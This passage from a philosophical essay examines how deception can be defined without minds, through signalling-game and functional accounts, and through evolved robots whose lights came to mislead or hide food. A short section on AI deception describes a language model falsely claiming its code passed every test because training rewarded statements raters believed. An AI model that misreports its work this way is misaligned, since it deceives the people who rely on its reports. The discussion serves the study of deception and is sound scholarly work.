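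Even by the accuracy test, deception can persist when it is common. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) describe a population in which males can give a costly display. A quarter of the males are of high quality and always display, while low-quality males display a third of the time, so half of all displays come from low-quality males. Females accept half of the displays. A display from a low-quality male misleads females because it lowers the probability that he is of low quality from 3/4 to 1/2. This can continue indefinitely, because at the payoffs in the example neither side would gain by changing its behavior.

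For cases like the fireflies, several philosophers have tried to say what a signal means apart from the information it currently carries. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) bases this meaning on situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" gets its meaning from people who want to warn each other, and would keep it even if most cries were false alarms. In the same way, the flash means "receptive female of your species" because of how males and their potential mates use it, so a predator's flash is false however common it becomes. In the arena, if some robots gain by calling others to food, a light means "food here" even when it carries 0 bits of information. But if no robots ever had a common interest in the light, this account assigns it no meaning, as Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge.

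Shea and colleagues reach a similar result. They define a signal's "functional content" as the states in which it leaves both players better off than they would be without signaling, and a signal that occurs in any other state is false. Their account applies only at equilibrium, so Birch objects that it misses deception in a population that is still changing, such as the first firefly's imitation of the flash.

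Godfrey-Smith defines deception without appealing to false content. Some uses of a signal help keep the signaling system going, while others would undermine it if they became more common, and he calls the second kind deceptive. The predators' flashes, for example, work only because mates flash too. Fallis and Lewis reply with their seven-in-nine version of Game 1, where amphibious females could send M1 every time and males would still go to the beach. M1 then misleads without undermining the signaling system. But the reply depends on an example in which the misleading signal doesn't change what the male does.

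Birch proposes that a deceptive signal exploits a response that benefits the receiver in a different type of situation. The receiver responds only because the signal makes that situation more probable. A predator's flash still counts as deceptive when imitation is common, because it raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3. A light that carries 0 bits of information doesn't count, because it no longer makes food more probable. Birch can therefore disagree with Skyrms and Barrett about whether a robot deceives when it shows such a light at an empty place, and neither side needs to claim that any robot has a mind.

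### Rogue senders and fair codes

Gregory McWhirter compares each sender with the rest of the population. As Fallis and Lewis explain his account, a sender misuses a signal if the actual state is more probable, and some false state less probable, when the signal comes from that sender than when it comes from an average one. Misuse is deception if it also meets Skyrms's conditions about benefit and harm.

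This account handles the lights well. A robot that lights up only at empty places misuses the signal when the average light indicates food with probability 0.6, and still misuses it after that probability has fallen to 0.3, because its own lights never mark food. It deceives other robots as long as they follow its light and are worse off for it. In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter also applies the definition to begging chicks and to bluffing by mantis shrimps, and argues that the definition allows universal deception at equilibrium.

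There is no misuse, though, when all senders have the same habits, because none departs from the average. If all the robots in the arena lit their lamps at the same mixture of places with and without food, none would be a deceiver by this definition, even if each gained whenever its light drew others to an empty place. Misuse can also be helpful. Birch points out that a sender who conveys more information than the others counts as misusing the signal, so identifying deception depends mostly on the conditions about who gains and who is harmed.

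In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. A sender's list and a receiver's list together form a code that turns states into acts, and he thinks the players care about the whole code. In Game 1, the code that is best for females gives them 10 on average and males 8.67. The code that is best for males gives them 10 and females 4.67. A team that wanted to be fair might choose the midpoint, which gives females 7.33 and males 9.33.

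Under the lists for this compromise, M1 sends the male to dry land, M2 to the water and M3 to the beach. Terrestrial females send M3 with probability 0.7 and M1 otherwise, amphibious females send M3 with probability 0.3 and M2 otherwise, and aquatic females always send M2. When an amphibious female sends M3, the probability of her true type drops from 1/3 to 0.3, while the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 0.7. She gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and M3 is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test, even though the players could have designed the code together to be fair to both.

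Martínez doesn't reject the definition, but he denies that "manipulation" describes what happens well. If senders manipulate receivers by withholding information, receivers can manipulate senders by withholding acts, as males do in the code that suits them best. But the fair code in his example isn't an equilibrium, because an amphibious female who always sent M3 would get 10 instead of her average of 4.4. Selection would pull the population away from that code unless something outside the game held it in place. Engineers could do that for a team of robots, so his objection is stronger for robots than for animals.

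An online reply, *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, accepts that senders and receivers have symmetrical powers but distinguishes signals optimized to reflect what matters for a decision from signals optimized to control that decision. This distinction seems right, but the game doesn't represent it, because two populations can have the same payoffs and the same lists even if one got them from a designer who wanted fairness and the other from selection for fooling receivers.

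### What the models can settle

Skyrms and his critics have defined deception without referring to minds. Their definitions differ, but each uses only payoffs, strategies and frequencies, and a robot with thirty connection weights can have all three. So someone who argues that simple agents can't deceive because they lack models of other agents can't claim that deception makes no sense without a believer to deceive.

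A critic can accept every calculation and still object that these definitions describe something other than deception. Fallis and Lewis choose between definitions by asking whether we would call an example deceptive, and those judgments come from outside the model. They trust the judgment about the empty cup and give up the one about the fireflies. Skyrms and Barrett keep the judgment about the fireflies by revising what the signal means. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who suspects that there may be "no neat, unitary concept" behind such judgments, since we mostly base them on human behavior.

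*Deception as Mimicry* argues that signaling games encourage poor definitions of deception, partly because they focus on deceptive signals, and defends an account based on function instead. A trait's function depends on why the trait is there, which a table of payoffs with two lists doesn't record.

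## Accounts that define deception by its function

Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, whether a signal is deceptive depends partly on its history, which payoff tables leave out. If they are right, inspecting a robot's controller won't show whether its light is deceptive.

### The definition and its two tests

On this account, a deceptive state can be a behavior, a body part or a sentence. It must have the function of causing a misinformative state and must succeed in causing one, because "deceive", like "convince", implies success. For example, a firefly whose flash fools nobody has only tried to deceive.

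"Function" here has a historical sense, which philosophers call etiological function or selected effect. A trait's function is what it did in the past that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts today, so the noise is a side effect. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. For tools, the designer's intention takes the place of natural selection. A screwdriver is for driving screws because somebody made it for that, even if nobody has ever used it.

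Female *Photuris* fireflies use a flash to lure males of the genus *Photinus*. Most of the flash's effects, such as using up energy and lighting the nearby grass, don't explain why the females flash like this. The habit persists because males respond to the flash as they would to a mate, which brings the females food. Misinforming males is therefore part of the flash's function.

A signal's history also distinguishes deception from error, which is Artiga and Paternotte's first test for a definition. If a capuchin monkey mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call, the call misinforms the group. But alarm calls exist because they were often accurate, so the call doesn't have the function of misinforming and isn't deceptive. Low-ranking capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the callers. Artiga and Paternotte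 count this as deception, so on their account the same sound can have different functions in different uses.

Their other test is that a definition should, where possible, cover what scientists and ordinary people call deception. Otherwise it would imply that most researchers are deeply confused about their own subject. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a monkey's deception is intentional, so a definition that sharply separates intentional from unintentional cases may exclude monkeys altogether.

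Birch accepts this test only in part. He treats "biological deception" as a technical term, like "altruism" in biology, and thinks it matters little whether its use matches ordinary intuitions. But he agrees that excluding the fireflies would be a serious problem, because biologists regard them as a core example. Treating the term this way seems right for biology, but it makes the account a weaker guide to what "deceive" means when people apply it to robots.

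### Why benefit and harm drop out

Most biologists require that deception benefit the deceiver, and many also require that it harm the victim. They can't use intentions to distinguish deception from error, so they use these benefits and harms instead. A definition that mentions function can make the distinction without them.

Artiga and Paternotte also argue that payoff requirements exclude genuine cases of deception. A chimpanzee named Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterward limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp persuaded Nikkie to leave him alone, Yeroen deceived him, whether or not Nikkie lost anything. People also tell white lies that help the listener. In an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, some participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot.

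Artiga and Paternotte had no real examples of animal deception that harms the deceiver, so they invented some. In one, a few monkeys become able to detect an elusive predator and warn the group with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The others' response to the call isn't the ideal way to escape, but it is better than staying put, while the caller attracts attention to itself. Fallis and Lewis reply that the caller's genes still benefit, because the call saves its relatives. They concede that their own approach may not capture human lies from which the liar gains nothing.

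Birch gives a real example of deception that helps its victims. Adult pied babblers, which are southern African birds, make a purring call when they bring food, and the young learn to come to it. After an alarm call, adults make the same purr without food, and fledglings follow it away from the predator. If this is deception, deception doesn't have to harm the victim. It isn't clear that the adults lose anything by making the call, so the argument against requiring that deception benefit the deceiver is weaker and depends mostly on human lies.

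### Four robots with the same light

Suppose that four robots light their lamps only at places without food, and that other robots follow the lights and leave the food to them. The lights look the same but have different histories:

| Robot | Why the light is there | Does it have the function of misleading? | Source of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | Earlier robots with this habit fed better because rivals followed their lights | Yes | Selection among the robot's ancestors |
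| Trained | The robot got more reward when rivals followed its light | Yes | The robot's own past |
| Designed | An engineer wanted to fool the rivals | Yes | The engineer's intention |
| Faulty | A short circuit switches the lamp on | No | None |

A simple calculation illustrates what it means for misleading to explain the evolved robot's light. Suppose that 10 robots in a population of 100 have the habit. They feed for 12 minutes while the others feed for 10, and each robot leaves copies in proportion to its feeding time. The ratio of robots with the habit to robots without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. It starts at 1 to 9, so if the advantage stays the same, after 20 generations it is

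1.2²⁰ / 9 ≈ 4.3,

which means that about 81 robots in 100 have the habit. Now rerun the process with rivals that can't detect the light. The robots with the habit no longer feed for longer than the others, so the ratio stays near 1 to 9 except for chance. If the habit spreads only when rivals can see the light, its effect on them explains why it is there.

The light doesn't have this function in the original 10 robots. Artiga and Paternotte consider a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They compare the misuse to a collective error, since its effect has not helped the mutation spread. McWhirter's definition, which compares senders with the average at a single time, could already count the misuse as deception. Artiga and Paternotte admit that there is no principled way to say how much history a function needs. They adopt Godfrey-Smith's idea that a trait's function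 depends on what has recently maintained it.

A deceptive trait can have a function even if it is temporary or would fail once everyone had it. This helps functional accounts answer the objection that such traits never last long enough to have functions, because victims keep evolving ways to detect them. For example, some male scorpion flies imitate females to get the insects that other males offer as gifts, and then give these to real females. This trick can't work if every male relies on it, but selection can still maintain it in some males.

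The evolved light's function is a function of the robots' own behavior, just as pumping is a function of the heart. The researchers have less claim to be the light's designers than dog breeders have to be the dachshund's, because breeders choose short legs deliberately, while the researchers might discover the light only after it has spread.

The trained robot at first lights its lamp at random. Whenever it feeds well, a learning rule strengthens the connections that were recently active. Lighting up at empty places draws rivals away and helps the robot feed, so the connections that produce this behavior grow stronger. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, allows functions to come from natural selection or a comparable selection process. This learning seems comparable because it keeps some responses and discards others according to their effects. If the engineer freezes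 the weights after training, the robot is as reactive as the evolved one, but its light still has the function it acquired during training.

In one respect, this function is more the trained robot's own than the evolved robot's function is, because it comes from the trained robot's past behavior, not its ancestors'. If the engineer rewards the robot for feeding, it may learn to mislead others without the engineer intending that. But if the engineer gives the robot a point each time a rival reaches an empty place, the engineer wants the rivals misled, and the function comes from both the engineer's intention and the robot's learning.

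The designed robot's light gets its function when the engineer installs the rule, even if no rival ever appears. Artiga and Paternotte treat human lies in a similar way. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his intention gave the sentence the function of producing a false belief. Clinton spoke the sentence himself, but in the robot's case the engineer has the intention and the robot produces the light. The light is deceptive under the definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether the robot or the engineer is the deceiver. Sætra's description of a robot as a tool of deception fits this case well.

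The faulty robot deceives nobody, even if it feeds better because of the short circuit. Krstić separates accidents from mistakes with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which you try to shoot your own donkey. It is an accident if your donkey moves as you fire and you hit your neighbor's, and a mistake if you shoot your neighbor's donkey because you think it is yours. The short circuit resembles the accident. A robot that signals food because its dirty sensor registers food in an empty corner doesn't deceive either, but it is closer to the mistake, because its light has the function of informing others and fails to do so.

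But suppose the fault is in a part of the controller that researchers copy into the next generation. If the copies spread because their lights draw rivals away, the descendants' lights acquire the function of misleading, although the wiring is the same as in the original faulty robot. You therefore need to know where a robot's rules came from to tell whether its light is deceptive in this sense, though not, as Billing pointed out, to tell whether the robot is reactive.

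Two identical robots could differ in whether they deceive because their histories differ, just as a perfect forgery differs from a genuine banknote only in its history. Some people will find this hard to accept. A more practical concern is that once you know a robot's fixed weights, its history doesn't help you predict its next move. The history is more useful for predicting what the population will do, since a light that spreads by misleading rivals will tend to disappear if they stop following it.

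### What the victim has to get wrong

Artiga and Paternotte did not define "misinformative state", and Birch argues that the obvious definitions fail. If it is a false belief, agents without beliefs can't be deceived. If it is any internal state that makes a false possibility more probable, as on Skyrms's notion of misinformation, their account of deception counts some helpful signals as deceptive.

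A robot with only one lamp illustrates the problem. Suppose an arena has 100 places, of which 20 have food, 20 have a battery charger and 60 are empty. A helpful robot lights its lamp at both food and chargers, because the lamp is its only way to tell teammates about either. When it lights the lamp at a charger, the probability of food rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although there is no food there. If the habit spread because of the internal state the light causes in teammates, the light has the function of causing a state that is misinformative in Skyrms's sense, so it counts as deceptive even though the robot is doing the best it can with one lamp.

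Birch's own definition avoids this result because it requires the sender to exploit a response that benefits the receiver in a different situation. Teammates approach the lamp because they benefit from doing so at both food and chargers, so the robot does not exploit their response. Birch agrees with Artiga and Paternotte that selection must have maintained the sender's strategy partly because of the receiver's response. He avoids the word "function" mainly because philosophers disagree about what functions are.

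Fallis and Lewis had earlier called the predatory firefly's flash merely sneaky. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they propose a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

In 2024, Artiga and Paternotte revised their definition in *Deception as Mimicry*. Under the new definition, a deceptive trait has the function of causing a false representation in the receiver, and it does this by partly copying something else, which they call the model. (A model in this sense, such as the flash of a *Photinus* female, is unrelated to a partner model.) A stick insect copies a twig, so a bird that sees the insect represents a twig when there isn't one. The copy only has to be good enough for the receiver's senses, and the model need not be a particular object. One caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species, and a liar can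 copy what an honest person would say even if nobody has ever spoken that sentence.

The revision excludes the helpful robot, since its light gives teammates incomplete information but doesn't have the function of making them represent something false. It also excludes most pure concealment. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad. A bird can't tell which one it is facing, but the resemblance doesn't give it a false representation. Similarly, a robot that evolves to keep its lamp dark near food, so that others won't find the food, conceals it without deceiving anyone, unless the dark lamp makes the others represent the place as empty.

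The revised definition does not require the deceiver to represent anything. The victim needs a representation, but it can be about food or twigs rather than another agent. The definition therefore does not support the argument from missing models, which depends on the deceiver needing a representation.

Very simple victims pose a problem. When a rival follows a robot's misleading blue light, the rival's input for blue light correctly registers blue light, so it is unclear whether anything in the rival falsely represents food. *Deception as Mimicry* mentions a simple theory on which, if a mechanism has the function of producing an internal state in response to something, the state represents that thing. If the mechanism's function is to respond to blue light, the rival has made no error. But if selection shaped how the controller uses that input because lights led earlier robots to food, one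 could say that the input also represents food in that direction, and that it is wrong when the place is empty.

Whether these robots can deceive each other under the revised definition depends on which description is better, and that isn't obvious. Artiga and Paternotte face the same question about bacteria, which exchange signals but may not represent anything. They reply that bacteria may have a minimal kind of cognition, and that if they don't, their signaling merely resembles deception by sharing some of its typical features, such as a benefit to the sender. The 2018 definition, combined with Skyrms's notion of misinformation, easily covers simple robots but also counts helpful signals as deception. The 2024 definition excludes helpful signals but leaves it doubtful whether the simplest robots can deceive.

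### People who don't know why their tricks work

Krstić applied the functional account to deception between people in 2024 and to self-deception in 2025. In one of his examples, women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the plant belladonna to enlarge their pupils. Pupils grow when someone looks at a person they find sexually stimulating, so according to Krstić, large pupils made the women more attractive by giving a false impression of sexual interest. The women knew that the extract made them look better but not why, so they couldn't have intended to mislead anyone about their interest. Krstić still counts this as deception because the extract had the function of causing the false impression.

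He compares the women to the predatory firefly, which, loosely speaking, is after food and knows nothing about being mistaken for a mate. The comparison depends on his explanation of why large pupils are attractive. If people simply like the look of large pupils, the drops misled nobody. Even if his explanation is correct, the women had ideas about what other people found beautiful. The example is evidence that deceivers don't need an intention to mislead, but it doesn't show that they can deceive without any model of others.

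Krstić separates a behavior's function from its result. Drawing on the philosopher Justin Garson, he says that the heart's function is to beat, and that circulating blood is a result. Likewise, the function of the firefly's flash is to mislead, and the result is food. But if functions are always the nearest effects, it isn't clear why the flash's function is to mislead rather than to produce a pattern of light. Artiga, Schulte and Fresco have argued against this view, saying that some functions are more distant effects. The 2018 definition doesn't seem to need Krstić's restriction, because a flash can have the function of getting food by misleading males.

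The traditional definition of deception, which requires an intention to deceive, seems to make self-deception impossible. To deceive yourself intentionally, you would have to know that something is false while getting yourself to believe it, and you would have to hide your own plan from yourself. Krstić avoids both problems by not requiring an intention. Suppose a man who keeps failing at work blames his boss, which makes him less anxious. If blaming the boss has the function of misleading in this situation, and he ends up misled, he has deceived himself without intending to.

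The function of such a behavior is much harder to find out than that of a robot's light, as Krstić admits. A man who ignores signs that his wife married him for money may be misleading himself or just avoiding a painful sight. Nobody can rerun his past with one factor changed, as researchers can with a simulated population. Krstić also includes parents who blame themselves for a child's death from leukemia, self-blame that seems only to harm them. He points out that harmful traits can persist for a while, but it is still unclear what would have given the parents' behavior the function of misleading.

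Krstić prefers the functional account to definitions based on signals because some deceivers send no signal. He also prefers it to an account he helped develop, which defines deception as a kind of manipulation, because he thinks manipulation still lacks a satisfactory definition.

### Definitions for AI systems

Researchers who study AI deception also often avoid the question of intention. In their survey, Park and colleagues (2023) don't strictly require that a system have the goal of producing false beliefs. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call their definition functional. They count a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the signaler's and acts reasonably on it in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the signaler.

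"Functional" has a different meaning here, because the definition concerns a signal's effects and doesn't require that past effects explain why the system sends it. The definition includes the benefit condition that Artiga and Paternotte reject. It doesn't mention intentions, but it does refer to the signaler's belief, so it may not apply to a robot with thirty weights. Chen and colleagues associate theory of mind with definitions from cognitive science, but they also list some abilities a system needs to deceive, including perceiving the world and itself and planning strategically. A light-emitting robot doesn't plan, so this list describes more sophisticated deceivers.

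If intention does matter, it may be hard to find inside a network. The 2025 essay *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that finding a variable in a model's algorithm isn't enough to establish an intention. Researchers might find an internal quantity that rises whenever a model says something false, but they would still have to show that it plays the role of an intention to mislead. Under the functional account, they would instead examine how training produced the false statements. If a model falsely says that its code passed every test, and training reinforced such statements because human raters believed them, the statements have the function of misleading. A wrong date that the model gives because its training data contained the error doesn't have that function.

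### Is the robot any more a deceiver than a flower?

Passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs about to hatch. *Heliconius* butterflies, whose caterpillars eat the plant, avoid such eggs, so selection favored flowers with these structures. Artiga and Paternotte count the structures as deceptive. A critic can accept this evolutionary explanation but reply that it explains only why the butterflies keep being misled. The flower doesn't do anything to them, and nobody would call it a deceiver in the sense that a con artist is one. If the robot's light is deceptive only in the way the flower's false eggs are, the functional account hasn't shown that the robot deceives in any interesting sense.

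Defenders can reply that the history is essential because it separates deception from mere misleading. Fallis and Lewis, who use a benefit condition instead of function, agree. They say that a definition of a phenomenon ideally wouldn't explain why it occurs, but that deceptive signals differ from merely misleading ones because there is an explanation for why senders send them. A con artist also fits the functional definition, since an intention is one possible source of a function. The definition doesn't imply that con artists and flowers are alike in other respects.

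This is a good defense of calling the light deceptive, but it doesn't fully justify calling the robot a deceiver. The definition applies to states, and we don't usually describe a whole organism or machine by the function of one of its parts. Birch partly fills this gap by requiring that a deceptive signal belong to a strategy, meaning a heritable pattern of the form "if in context C, perform behavior B". He doesn't try to cover fixed camouflage. The robot's rule has this form, because the robot lights up in some places and not in others, while the flower's false eggs are there regardless of conditions. So the robot is somewhat more like a con artist than the flower is, because it acts selectively.

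The difference is small, though. Unlike a con artist, the evolved robot can't try another trick when its rivals stop following the light. A new trick can appear only in later generations, if a random change to the weights misleads rivals in a different way and selection preserves it.

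## Robots that evolved misleading signals

On a functional account, an evolved robot's light signal is deceptive only if it spread because it misled other robots. The experiment by Floreano and colleagues is a good test case, although they designed it to find out under what conditions communication evolves rather than to study deception. The misleading signal appeared in one of the experiment's four versions.

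### The arena and the four treatments

The arena is a square three meters wide, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both glow red, so a robot can see them from anywhere but can't tell them apart. The food stands on a disc of gray paper and the poison on a black one. A robot can detect the paper's color only with sensors on its underside, after it has driven onto the disc. It gains a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and loses one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. A trial lasts one minute, and a robot's score is its total over ten trials.

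Ten robots share an arena, but only eight fit around the food, and they sometimes push each other away from it. Each robot has a ring around its body that can glow blue. The light itself carries no penalty, but a robot that lights up while feeding may attract others and lose its place.

A population had 1,000 robots in 100 colonies of ten. The first generation had random connection weights and no information about how to move or find food. The researchers selected 200 robots, recombined and mutated their genomes to produce the next 1,000, and repeated this for 500 generations. They bred the robots in a physics simulation. When they loaded evolved controllers into real robots, the real robots behaved as the simulated ones had.

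The four treatments varied whether a colony contained ten clones or ten unrelated robots and whether the researchers selected the best individuals or the members of the best colonies. They ran each treatment 20 times, starting from new random weights each time, and ran versions with the lamps disabled for comparison.

In three of the treatments, the robots evolved light signals that helped their colonies. When colonies consisted of clones and selection acted on whole colonies, robots in 12 of the 20 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight populations they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light. The same light indicated food in some populations and poison in others, so the robots' design did not fix its meaning. Signaling food worked better (an average score of about 260, compared with 197), but none of these populations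 switched signals during the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have stopped the signaling from working.

### Ten inputs and three outputs

The controller has one input for food, one for poison, four for red light and four for blue light. Each color has four inputs because the robot divides its all-round view into quarters. Every input connects directly to all three outputs, with nothing in between, which makes 30 connections. Each output is

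y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀),

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are that output's weights, each between −1 and 1. The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. Two outputs set the speed and direction of the robot's tracks. The third controls the lamp, which is on whenever its weighted sum is above zero.

One strongly negative weight is enough to make a robot light up everywhere except at the food. Suppose, to simplify, that the red light adds 0.3 to the lamp's sum wherever the robot is, and that the food input has a weight of −0.8 to the lamp. The sum is then 0.3 away from the food, which turns the lamp on, and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 at the food, which turns it off.

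The food and poison inputs also give the robot its only memory, because each takes about three seconds to fade after contact. An input's value is 0.95ⁿ after n steps of 50 milliseconds. In the example, the robot's lamp stays off after a rival pushes it off the food until 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ drops below 0.3, which takes 20 steps, or one second.

The robot is still reactive despite this small memory. The trace fades on the same schedule whatever happens around the robot, and it records a past contact, so it isn't a prediction.

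No input represents another robot. Each blue input is the average amount of blue in a quarter of the view, so one lamp nearby and several lamps far away can produce the same number. A robot with its lamp off affects another's inputs only by blocking some of the red light, as robots do when they crowd around the food. The inputs don't distinguish one rival from another, or a feeding rival from a lost one.

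*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, describes an eleventh input, which is always −1 and brings the number of weights to 33. This input lets the robot act even when it senses nothing. It doesn't respond to other robots, so the controller has no partner model with or without it.

### Lights away from the food

The misleading lights evolved among unrelated robots that the researchers selected individually. In all 20 populations, the robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20, other robots still tended to approach blue light, although one would expect them to evolve to avoid it. If approach and avoidance were equally likely, 17 or more populations would show approach only about once in 780 tries.

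This was also the only treatment in which the lamps made colonies worse at feeding. According to Mitri, these colonies scored 4.7% lower than colonies with disabled lamps, while in the other treatments the lamps raised scores by 7.1% to 16.7%.

Floreano and colleagues propose an explanation for why robots kept approaching lights that were away from the food. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, so there was more blue light near the food even though no robot was signaling its location. Robots that used the light as a cue and drove toward it found the food faster, so selection favored them. Robots that lit up elsewhere then had an advantage, because their lights drew rivals away from the food.

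Two findings support this. When the researchers made the lamps flash at random throughout, the robots did evolve to approach blue light. And in the populations with misleading lights, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light had become less useful.

Later work also supports the idea that useful cues can come before signals. Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, bred pairs of simulated robots on a circular track with a nest and five possible food sites. The sender could detect food but could communicate with the receiver only in the nest. The researchers expected the sender to indicate the food's location with a signal whose strength it could adjust, but receivers came to rely on when the sender returned and how long it stayed, which depended on how far away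 the food was. In all 40 populations, receivers began to beat the best score possible without communication soon after the sender's timing varied with the food's location (1.4 generations later on average). Neither robot could gain by misleading the other, because the score was the time the receiver spent at the food. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether senders exploit a cue once others follow it.

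The evidence is weaker for the last step of the proposed history, in which robots lit up far from the food because this drew rivals away. The random-light experiment and the weakening attraction both concern how robots respond to lights, so neither directly shows why robots lit up where they did. Floreano and colleagues offer the history only as a "potential explanation".

### How the lights lost their information

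In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this treatment again in more detail. They first forced every lamp to be on half the time at random. From the third generation on, there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere in the arena, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly more likely to approach blue light than to avoid it.

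To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue they contained. They then counted how often the food was in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, until the robot reached the food. If p₁ to p₄ are those proportions, the information is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and H_max = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. I is 0 if the food is equally often in each quarter, and 1 if it is always in a quarter of the same rank.

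They then let the lamps evolve. Information rose as robots gathered at the food, and it peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. Information is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, so even at the peak the light was only a rough guide to the food. Information then fell steeply until generation 46. From generation 53 on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and in almost every generation they were also less likely to light up near the food than elsewhere.

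This index is limited as a measure of deception. It measures how well the lights predict the food's direction, not whether they lead robots toward it, so it would also be 1 if the food were always in the darkest quarter. A low score means that the lights revealed little, not that they pointed the wrong way.

Robots continued to approach the light slightly more often than they avoided it. To test this, the researchers placed each robot near a stationary robot with its lamp on and recorded whether it moved closer or farther away. After generation 36, the average response was 0.06, or about six more approaches than retreats in every 100 tests. When lamps flashed at random, the average was 0.2.

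Some attraction to light survived, even though robots lit up less at the food than elsewhere, because so many robots were at the food. Suppose that six of the ten robots are at the food with their lamps on 13% of the time, the average that Mitri and colleagues found in the last generations. The other four are scattered around the arena with their lamps on half the time (the numbers other than 13% are invented). On average, 0.78 lamps are on at the food and two are on elsewhere. But the food's disc covers only 2.4% of the arena, so the light there is about 16 times as dense. The food is therefore the brightest spot even though most of the lit lamps are elsewhere. A robot will often do well by heading for the most light, but it will usually find nothing if it heads for a single lamp.

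### Why suppression stopped short

Selection did not remove all light from the food. Mitri and colleagues argue that this is because selection weakened as it succeeded. When the light is informative, robots follow it strongly, and a robot that lights up while feeding is harmed by the crowd it attracts. Selection therefore favors darkness at the food. But as more robots go dark, the light becomes less informative, others respond to it less, and lighting up at the food does less harm. Eventually selection is only just strong enough to offset the mutations that make robots light up there again.

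To test this, they measured how strongly lighting up near the food was associated with a poor score in each generation. This association was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as the argument requires, but the support is modest because the correlation between the strength of the association and the attraction to blue light averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

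The researchers also reduced the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the light was just as informative. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, which made up for each robot lighting up less often.

Weak selection also left the robots very different from each other. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. About a third (32.6%) tended to move away from blue light, and 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. The minority that lit up near the food helped keep blue light a useful cue for finding it.

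### Misleading or concealing

A robot can mislead others with a false signal, by lighting its lamp where there is no food, or conceal food by keeping its lamp dark there and sending no signal. In 2007, Floreano and colleagues emphasized the light far from the food and called the strategy "deceptive". In 2009, Mitri and colleagues emphasized the darkness at the food and wrote that robots evolved to "conceal" and "suppress" information.

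The thesis and the 2007 paper seem to describe the same robots, since Mitri explains in the thesis that the method of selection was identical. The thesis also repeats much of the paper without the word "deceptive". For example, a "deceptive signaling strategy" becomes a signaling strategy that lowered performance. Mitri summarizes the result by saying that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a review of their work, Floreano and Keller (2010) say only that altruistic communication never evolved among unrelated robots selected individually. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) call the signals of unrelated robots "unreliable".

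One good reason for this retreat is the way the researchers measured signaling in 2007. According to the thesis, they took the proportion of time that a robot's lamp was on near the food and subtracted the proportion near the poison. A robot that flashes half the time everywhere scores 0. If it then evolves to stay dark near the food but flashes as often as before everywhere else, it scores −0.5. The score therefore can't distinguish a robot that has started sending false signals from one that has stopped sending true ones.

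The 2009 results favor the second description. Mitri and colleagues report that robots evolved to light up less, especially near the food. We would expect this if selection acted mainly on how much the robots lit up there. As the example with a weight of −0.8 illustrates, a change to one connection could produce most of the decrease.

A robot that stays dark while it feeds gains immediately, because fewer rivals come to push it away. A robot that lights up at an empty place gains only if it reaches the food later, while the robots it attracted are still elsewhere. Until then, the extra space at the food benefits the unrelated competitors already there. Selection could still favor the false light, but probably less strongly than it favors staying dark at the food.

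On the other hand, unrelated robots did more than turn off their lamps. In a later experiment with groups of eight, Mitri varied how closely the robots were related and found no significant difference in how much they lit up overall. But unrelated robots lit up less near the food, and more near the poison and elsewhere, than closely related ones. This looks more like false signaling, though related robots are a poor standard of comparison because they benefit from keeping their lamps dark at empty places, which makes their lights at the food more reliable.

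Robots that can't see blue light would be a better baseline, since their lights can't affect each other's behavior. Mitri bred such robots to check that relatedness affected scores through the lights, and found that it made no significant difference to their scores. If unrelated robots that can see blue light don't light up at empty places more than unrelated robots that can't, the light there is probably left over from the random flashing of the first generations.

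The lower scores of colonies with lamps are also ambiguous evidence that the lights misled robots. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that strongly approached or strongly avoided blue light. These robots had an average score of 0.01, while those with the best kind of response averaged 0.29. If this small group had also averaged 0.29, the population's average would have risen by only 0.023 × 0.28, or about 0.006. That is a 2% or 3% improvement, so these robots seem to account for only about half of the 4.7% loss.

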